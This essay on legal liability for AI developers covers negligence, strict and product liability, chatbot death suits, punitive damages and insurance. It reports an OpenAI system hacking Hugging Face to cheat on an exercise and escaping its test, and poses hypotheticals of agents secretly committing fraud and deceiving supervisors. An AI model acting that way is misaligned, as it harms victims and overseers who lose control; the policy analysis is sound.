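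Strict liability also rewards precautions that courts rarely ask about. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects courts to ask whether AI developers used established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a model yet.

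Suppose holding the model back for three months would cost another $12 million and cut the remaining chance of harm from 1% to 0.2%. Waiting would prevent $16 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable company would come out $4 million ahead. A company liable only for negligence would have no financial reason to wait if courts never considered the timing of a release.

The drawback is that a developer pays for the harm but doesn't collect all the benefits. If the $25 million project would also give rivals and the public $15 million of benefits that the company can't charge for, releasing the model would leave society $10 million better off, but strict liability would still stop the release. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability slows innovation only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, because customers will pay higher prices for a valuable product. This is true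 of benefits to customers, but not of benefits to everyone else.

Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle on an estimate of the risk before it can write a rule, while a liable company acts on its own estimate and pays if it is wrong. But this means an overconfident company has the least incentive to take care. If it believes the precaution would only cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it expects to save $2 million in damages and won't spend $10 million on it.

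### Could Hugging Face prove negligence?

In July 2026, an AI system from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. If an employee had done this, OpenAI would have had to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. But Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee or a person. Hugging Face would therefore have to show that OpenAI or its staff had been careless, and that this caused its losses.

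Weil thinks that would be difficult. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and tested them in an isolated environment. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, but that may have been reasonable, since testers learn more from a less restricted model. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* are more optimistic about such claims. When an agent escapes during a company's own test, no customer shares the blame, and the company may well have known that its model could hack.

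Weil wrote in July, before the report that staff had warned about security months earlier while executives called for faster testing. Evidence like this could turn a weak negligence claim into a strong one. Plaintiffs usually get it only after they sue, when a court can order the company to hand over its documents.

Negligence also covers only harm that the company could have foreseen. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that this would be hard to show if a model did something harmful for the first time. Each published incident makes similar ones easier to foresee, as do the companies' own warnings about their technology. Axios notes that the most candid companies create the most evidence against themselves, and expects their lawyers to press them to be less candid. If that happens, liability will make developers more careful but less open, which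 would weaken the safety reports that outsiders rely on.

Liability deters carelessness less when carelessness is hard to prove. If victims could prove it only a quarter of the time, skipping the $10 million precaution would cost the company $10 million in expected damages instead of $40 million, so the company would have no financial reason to take the precaution.

Courts have some ways to make fault easier to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says a court could infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. California's AB 316 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. They can still dispute whether the harm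 was foreseeable or whether the AI caused it.

Even when developers are held liable, contracts may shift the cost to their customers. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't cancel the claims of someone who never signed it. But if a developer can recover the money from its customers, it has less reason to make the model safer, and the customers can't fix the model themselves.

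### Is a chatbot a product?

Victims can also sue under product liability law, which requires the maker of a defective product to compensate the people it injures. Victims of a manufacturing fault don't have to prove carelessness, but when the complaint is about the design, American courts often ask whether a safer alternative was practical, which is close to the test for negligence.

Product liability traditionally applies to products, not services. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". If judges agree, the product liability claims against OpenAI will fail, though negligence claims could continue.

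The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son took his own life after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the chatbot's design and missing warnings go forward. The National Law Review says the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement matters less because the judge was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and the parties settled before any court ruled on whether the company was liable.

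Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech, but other courts may be more receptive. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide to edible mushrooms. They sued the publisher and lost, because the appeals court feared that liability would inhibit anyone who wrote about a practical subject.

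FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warns that developers facing broad liability would stop their chatbots from answering useful questions about medicine or home repairs. That is plausible, and the users who lost those answers would have no one to sue. The concern applies much less to an agent that breaks into a server, and FIRE accepts that such an agent may raise different issues from a chatbot that gives bad advice.

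The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Judges can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

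The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, partly by letting courts presume that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it expected no agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on national law, which can still be demanding for developers. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers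 themselves.

### Tigers, dynamite and frontier models

American courts impose strict liability on a few activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay if debris hits a passer-by, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, even if the fence was good. Weil would add frontier AI development to the list. OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, but its models still escaped.

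Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* that strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciphering new research to decide what reasonable care means. Under Porcaro's version, a company hosting a model and the person using it could both be liable for the full harm.

Calo thinks courts are unlikely to go this far under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Usefulness alone can't decide the question, because blasting is useful too. The bigger obstacle may be that the doctrine is meant for uncommon activities, and using AI is now very common. Weil's proposal has a better chance than Porcaro's on this point, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models, while anyone can use one.

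Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through fraudulent emails. The user couldn't have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the victims would only need to show that the agent's conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay damages, however careful it had been.

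Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. The bill lets courts infer the same state of mind in an AI system that they would infer in a person who behaved the same way, unless the developer rebuts the inference. The bill's standard is stricter than negligence but milder than the strict liability that tiger owners face, because the developer pays nothing if its AI behaves properly and an accident happens anyway.

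### The suits over chatbots and deaths

FIRE reports that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. The largest group is in San Francisco, where a state court is handling 12 suits against OpenAI together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They blame a "sycophantic" design that flatters users, and accuse OpenAI of rushing the product to market without adequate testing.

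The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that consolidated the first eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. They cite a California law that makes it a crime to help or encourage someone to commit suicide. If the argument succeeds, they won't need to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done, which is the hardest part of most negligence claims against developers.

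Bringing the cases together does not show whether they are sound. Neither does a ruling on 13 April 2026 over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI, his in federal court and hers in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal judge let both suits continue because they raise different questions. One is about whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and the other is about whether it encouraged harm to someone else.

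It may be harder to hold a developer liable for harm to people other than its users. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Florida authorities, who opened their own investigation, say the chatbot answered questions about where to find the most students and what type of gun to use. A ruling on the company's motion would help show how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users.

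These rulings show that plaintiffs can get past the first attempts to have their cases thrown out, which gives developers a reason to change their products before any verdict. None of the rulings decides whether a developer has to pay for a death.

### The autumn 2026 push

After the summer's break-ins, people who agree on little else supported liability. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, all endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable for what their systems do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that making the creators liable is "the best way to guarantee safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

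Liability appeals to opponents of regulation partly because lawsuits need no new agency or detailed rulebook. Bessent also worried that the large companies would capture their regulators. But liability still involves the government, since judges and juries decide what a company should have done, often years later and knowing how things turned out.

Bessent was responding to what he described as the companies' request for a liability exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety with each other. That is mainly a matter of competition law, and it would not by itself stop injured people from suing. OpenAI had supported a proposal much closer to an exemption, Illinois Senate Bill 3444. It would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion in property damage if they had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or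 recklessly. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Anthropic calls the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In the opening example, a company that had published its plans could, under the bill, have skipped the $10 million precaution through ordinary carelessness without paying for the resulting harm. The act Illinois passed in July instead did not change existing claims.

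On 30 September, the day after the companies signed their accord at the White House, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs it, said that AI developers should face the same standards as other manufacturers and pay when a faulty product hurts people. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, and asked for more public reporting. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the accord because companies could stop being "morally bound". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

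The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is less strict than Hawley's language at the hearing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, people who knowingly run an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

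This would close a gap in existing computer crime law, which covers people who "intentionally" break into a system. It would also remove any argument about foreseeability in a case like Hugging Face's, where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. But the victim would still have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable, which Weil thinks is the hardest point to prove.

Other proposals go further.

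| Proposal | When a developer would have to pay | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | When a defective AI system, classed as a product, causes harm | Introduced in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act (US Senate) | For negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Under strict product liability, when a chatbot injures a user | In committee, November 2026 |
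| Rhode Island SB 358 | When an AI system commits a wrong that neither the user nor an intermediary intended or could foresee | Introduced in 2025 |

The Trump America AI Act, drafted by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That could make it harder for developers to pass the cost of liability on to customers. New Jersey's bill may be too broad. The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) points out that it covers anyone who makes a chatbot available, so a shop with an automated assistant on its website could be strictly liable for a model it didn't build.

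### Open models and other objections

Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push the leading companies into their customers' businesses. It might not work partly because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Open models are the hardest case for liability. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, withdraw the model and charge enough to cover expected damages. Once it publishes the model's files, it can do none of this, and other people can strip out the safeguards. A developer that had to pay for everything strangers did with its model might stop publishing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes this objection to several state proposals. Bessent wants developers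 to be liable for what they build and also wants more American open models to compete with China's, and strict liability would put those aims in conflict.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving something away does not excuse people from taking care, and compares special treatment for open models to a now discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits. This is a good argument for applying negligence to open models, since a developer can reasonably test a model before publishing it. It supports strict liability less well, because the developer would then also pay for misuse that no reasonable test could have prevented.

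Liability could hurt customers' businesses by giving developers a reason to control how their models are used. A company that sells access to its model depends on thousands of customers to use it carefully. If it must pay for their mistakes, it may prefer to offer the finished service itself, for instance by running an AI accountancy firm instead of selling access to accountants. Third parties might be safer, but fewer independent firms would build products on frontier models.

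Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* that American law has largely shielded railways, electricity companies and telephone networks from liability for what their users do, but not for their own misconduct. Ball would do the same for AI, so a developer wouldn't pay for a customer's fraud but would pay if a model escaped during an internal test and started scamming people. A sceptic of broad liability could therefore support it for the incidents of 2026, almost all of which began inside the companies. However, Ball's approach would do little for the victims of people who use a model as a weapon.

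### When liability chills innovation

Ball also argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative American technologies have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. These examples can't show that limited liability caused the successes. US law has capped nuclear power's liability since 1957, yet the industry still stalled there, partly because of strict safety rules.

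The best measurement comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients injured by faulty jaw implants sued the manufacturer, which went bankrupt, and DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Suits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' sales, so several stopped selling to implant makers rather than risk more lawsuits.

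In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for medical implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the risk of being sued rose for suppliers of implant materials. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting in plastics did not change significantly. The lawsuits therefore reduced innovation mainly at firms that depended on the suppliers. In 1998 Congress gave the suppliers broad protection from such suits.

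Frontier developers are also suppliers, since hospitals, banks and software companies build products on their models. But selling access to models is their main business, so they are much less likely than DuPont to stop supplying customers for fear of lawsuits. They would probably raise prices or restrict the riskiest uses instead. A company that publishes an open model and earns little or nothing from its users is most like DuPont, so the implant study is a stronger warning about open models than about Anthropic or OpenAI.

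Liability can also encourage innovation, because a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to invest in inventions that prevent them. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment. Consistent with this, Rogers found that severe injuries from medical devices declined after deregulation where the threat of lawsuits was greater. The effect seems to depend on who has to pay. Liability for doctors increased demand for safer devices, but a supplier that earned almost nothing from implants stopped supplying them because it could be held liable.

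## Why might lawsuits fail to prevent large harms?

The threat of damages makes a company careful only if it expects to pay them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and rules set in advance depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it might cause, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought that knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, but that harms too large for a company to pay for, or that never lead to a lawsuit, favour regulation.

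### What companies know

A developer knows its own models better than officials do. It trained them, sees how customers use them, and can tell how much a safeguard would cost. Officials need the same information to write a rule and have to get most of it from developers. Under strict liability, the company can weigh the danger against the cost itself. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that regulators are good at requiring established safety practices, while a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones.

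This is a good argument for liability where developers have experience to learn from, as with bad medical advice or leaked customer records. It is weaker for catastrophes, because no developer has seen its model start an epidemic, and governments know things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying the dangers of their models, because the findings could become evidence against them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) therefore suggest in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document these risks.

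They also see a danger in letting each company act on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model with a 1% chance of causing serious harm. They estimate the chance at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, which is right on average. If each company releases its model only when its own estimate is below 0.5%, only the company that most underestimated the danger goes ahead. A test that all five had to pass would not favour the most optimistic company in this way.

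### What each system costs

Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas officials have to check and enforce rules every year. Suppose rules for frontier developers cost $20 million a year to run, and a lawsuit over a serious accident costs the two sides $50 million combined. If such an accident happens once every ten years, lawsuits cost an average of $5 million a year, $15 million less than the rules.

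Liability loses its advantage of lower running costs when harms are common, because each claim needs its own lawyers and experts. The difference in running costs is small compared with the damage a catastrophe would do, so it is only a minor point in liability's favour.

### Harms that never reach a court

If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Other harms are too small for each victim to sue over alone. A model that costs a million people $50 each does $50 million of damage, but a $50 loss isn't worth hiring a lawyer. American class actions let victims sue together, but only if they can find out that the same thing happened to all of them. Disinformation or election interference may not give any individual grounds to sue.

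Weil replies that AI harms should be easier to trace than climate damage, which nobody can tie to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare support him, since the public now knows whose agents were responsible. But Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them, and a company that stayed silent might never face a claim.

Courts won't hold a developer liable for some harms because its actions caused them too indirectly. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies use it to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that hurts someone. No judge would make Meta pay for that. Foreign developers are also hard to hold liable, and Weil notes that victims may be unable to collect from a developer with few assets in their country. Governments are often immune from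 lawsuits, and damages would have little influence on officials who answer to voters.

Even a successful claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before then. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the law on what developers owe the public may develop too slowly to guide them. Companies do fear long, expensive lawsuits, but by the time a court decides what reasonable care required for a model released in 2026, the developer will probably have replaced that model many times.

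### Harm larger than the company

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, a benefit to society greater than its cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall only from $50 million to $25 million, and it would not buy the precaution.

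Making liability strict doesn't help, because the company can't pay more than it has, whether or not it was careless.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $400 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more than that, so the threat of damages gives it a stronger reason to be careful than it gives a start-up with an equally dangerous model. But some harms would exceed the value of any company. At $10 million a life, an epidemic that killed a million people would be a $10 trillion loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges also sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they think such liability would be unfair.

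Liability still has some effect on a company in this position. The developer would buy any precaution that cost less than $25 million, and it might buy the $200 million one if that also prevented ordinary accidents whose damages it could afford to pay. Liability gives too little incentive mainly for expensive precautions that prevent only catastrophes.

### Character.AI runs out of money

A defendant can run out of money over much smaller harms. Character.AI, the chatbot company that families sued over their children's deaths, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, estimating its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*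 (2026).

By then the company had reached preliminary settlements with five families. The German site F-NEWS, citing Reuters, reports in *Character.AI ist insolvent* that the settlements were neither final nor paid. The families may now have to wait for payment alongside other creditors. Google also agreed to settle several of the suits and is not bankrupt, so the families may still get money from it.

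Character.AI has agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together they would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest figure the company gave for its liabilities, though it may have other assets.

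Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits and lets a court sell a company's assets free of many old claims, but states can still enforce their safety laws. National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026) explains that a state may obtain an order against a harmful practice even if it cannot collect a fine. The buyer remains responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and blamed the cost of computing and staff as well as its legal bills, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. But the suits also made it harder to sell. Its banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but saw the lawsuits and regulatory trouble as serious obstacles to a deal. Other chatbot companies have probably noticed, so the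 suits may have made them more careful even if the families are never paid in full. But lawsuits deter companies least when they are short of money, because a company that already expects to fail has little to lose from one more claim.

### Charging companies for near misses

A company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for a smaller accident. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies that cause smaller accidents for the catastrophes they risked. Courts normally just compensate victims, but they can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others.

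In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. The 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add the $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

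That sum would make the company bear the full risk only if such a deployment were sure to end in a lawsuit. Suppose instead that a company runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $1 trillion harm, which is $100 million in expectation, and that only 1% of such risks surface as a smaller accident that someone can sue over. The award then has to be

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

A developer worth $50 billion could pay that. Without punitive damages, the developer's expected cost from the catastrophe would be only $5 million, so Weil's reform would make the risk about twenty times as expensive for it.

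For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the award would be $100 billion, twice what the developer is worth. Halving the risk would reduce the award to $50 billion, which would still take everything the company has. The punitive damages would therefore give it no extra reason to halve the risk, unless the precaution also made the smaller accident less likely. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

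The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. This year's incidents suggest that they often do when agents misbehave. But someone who uses a model to make a pathogen may give no warning, and a capable model might behave well until it had the chance to do great harm. Weil accepts that liability works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

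A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If one jury put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, they would award $10 billion and $100 billion, and nobody has the data to show which was right. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed. But a rough estimate is enough for many rules. Requiring a developer to guard its model weights makes sense at either level of risk, whereas the award changes tenfold.

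American law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In 1993, the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the fraud could have done much more harm. That precedent gives Weil's idea some support, but a company ordered to pay billions over a disaster that never happened would appeal.

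### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer would pay the premium when it deploys the model, not years later, and the insurer would question overconfident risk estimates because its own money is at stake. If an insurer covered the whole $1 trillion at a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have to charge at least $1 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer about $500 million, so it would be willing to spend $200 million to do that.

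Nobody seems able to sell that policy. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against the company and its rivals. The table shows what a developer worth $50 billion would save by halving the risk if it had partial insurance, or if the law capped its liability. Halving the risk still costs $200 million.

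| Most that the company and its insurer could have to pay | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, under a legal cap | $5 million |
| $50 billion, everything the company is worth | $25 million |
| $150 billion, with $100 billion of insurance added | $75 million |
| $400 billion, with $350 billion of insurance added | $200 million |

Insurance of $100 billion would triple the developer's incentive to prevent harm but still leave it too weak. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and van der Merwe and colleagues note doubts about how closely insurers supervise their customers. If a legislature required more cover than insurers would sell, a developer that couldn't self-insure would have to keep its model off the market. Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. Legislators would have to decide which models needed cover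 and how much, which requires some of the same knowledge as writing safety rules.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and caps their liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the cap is set at the most insurance available to the industry. When damage at one plant exceeds that plant's policy, all the operators contribute, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Frontier developers might watch one another more closely under a similar arrangement. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the operators do not pay for losses above it.

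Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI because a cap on liability weakens companies' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Nuclear regulators could make up for this because engineers know how to build a safe reactor, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Kierans and colleagues are more favourable, suggesting that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices and that a liability cap could encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily.

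A liability cap above what a company is worth would give the company almost no benefit, because it could not pay more than that anyway. A cap low enough to be a real reward would further weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm, as the table's $10 billion cap does. That might be worth accepting if the certified standards were good enough to replace the lost incentive, but nobody can yet show that they are for frontier AI.

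### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability could fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation, and supplement it afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the main policy because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on other people, and that other policies should cover what it misses.

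Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with Weil that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. Weil accepts that governments may need rules to protect models from foreign spies, and possibly rules on publishing open models.

They differ more over innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could stop projects whose benefits go mostly to the public. Weil would subsidise those benefits instead of letting companies pass their risks on to others. He also argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability, because officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax. That may be true of detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing for the state laws on frontier AI, which leave most technical choices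 to developers.

Weil expects negligence law to require only established safety practices, but courts have sometimes required more. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't carry one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. But radios were already on sale, whereas a court can't find a developer negligent for failing to use a safety method that nobody has invented. Strict liability therefore still gives developers a stronger reason to invent one.

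Weil's plan also requires legislatures to establish strict liability, allow punitive damages without malice and make insurance compulsory. The American bills that move in that direction are still proposals, while three states have passed rules for frontier developers. Under current law, liability is better described as a "gap-filler". Weil's reforms would make it much better at preventing accidents whose damages a company could pay, but it would still be weak against a catastrophe that came without warning.

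The new rules may make lawsuits more effective, because a breach can be used as evidence of negligence. But courts don't normally excuse a company just because it followed the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of making compliance a complete defense, because companies would then have little reason to do more than the rules required.

### Asking judges to regulate

Some plaintiffs now ask courts for injunctions, which are orders to stop dangerous conduct before it does more harm. An injunction works even against a company that couldn't pay damages.

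Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a state court to bar the company, while the case continues, from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state says it need not prove irreparable harm, which private plaintiffs usually must.

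Eight other states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that seven of their attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican White House opposes strict state rules on AI. The states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and seek penalties and changes to the product. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to restrict its work on models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

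On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Much of their evidence is what the companies' leaders have said about the danger.

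The nonprofits must first show that they have the right to sue. Under the California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice as a loss. State attorneys general don't have to meet this requirement.

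Public nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results. A California appeals court used the doctrine in 2017 to make paint companies pay to clean up lead paint in older homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. The nonprofits would need a broader reading of the doctrine than the California court's, because the lead was already in people's homes, while their main concern is what future models might do.

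If a judge did grant one of these orders, the court would have to decide who counts as an independent approver, or what it means for a model to be aligned with human values. The judge would be doing a regulator's job with no technical staff and mostly with evidence that the two sides chose to present. Florida's proposal would in effect require a licence to develop new models, which none of the three state statutes on frontier AI does.

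A court order also binds only the companies in the case. In its reply to Florida, OpenAI said that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it is fair, because an order against OpenAI alone would let its rivals overtake it without making their models any safer. Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November.

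## What can statutes do that the substitutes cannot, and where do statutes fail?

A statute can bind every company in an industry at once, even those that have promised nothing and have not been sued. Officials can then demand information that companies would rather keep private, and in some places they can block a model before it does harm.

### Powers that need a law

Statutes bind companies that decline voluntary agreements. Amazon and Microsoft could stay out of the White House accord, but Meta still has to meet the AI Act's requirements even though it stayed out of the EU's voluntary code. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because rivals would carry on, and a law that also binds those rivals weakens that reason. But statutes can't reach every developer, and one in China with no customers in California or Europe can ignore the AI laws of both.

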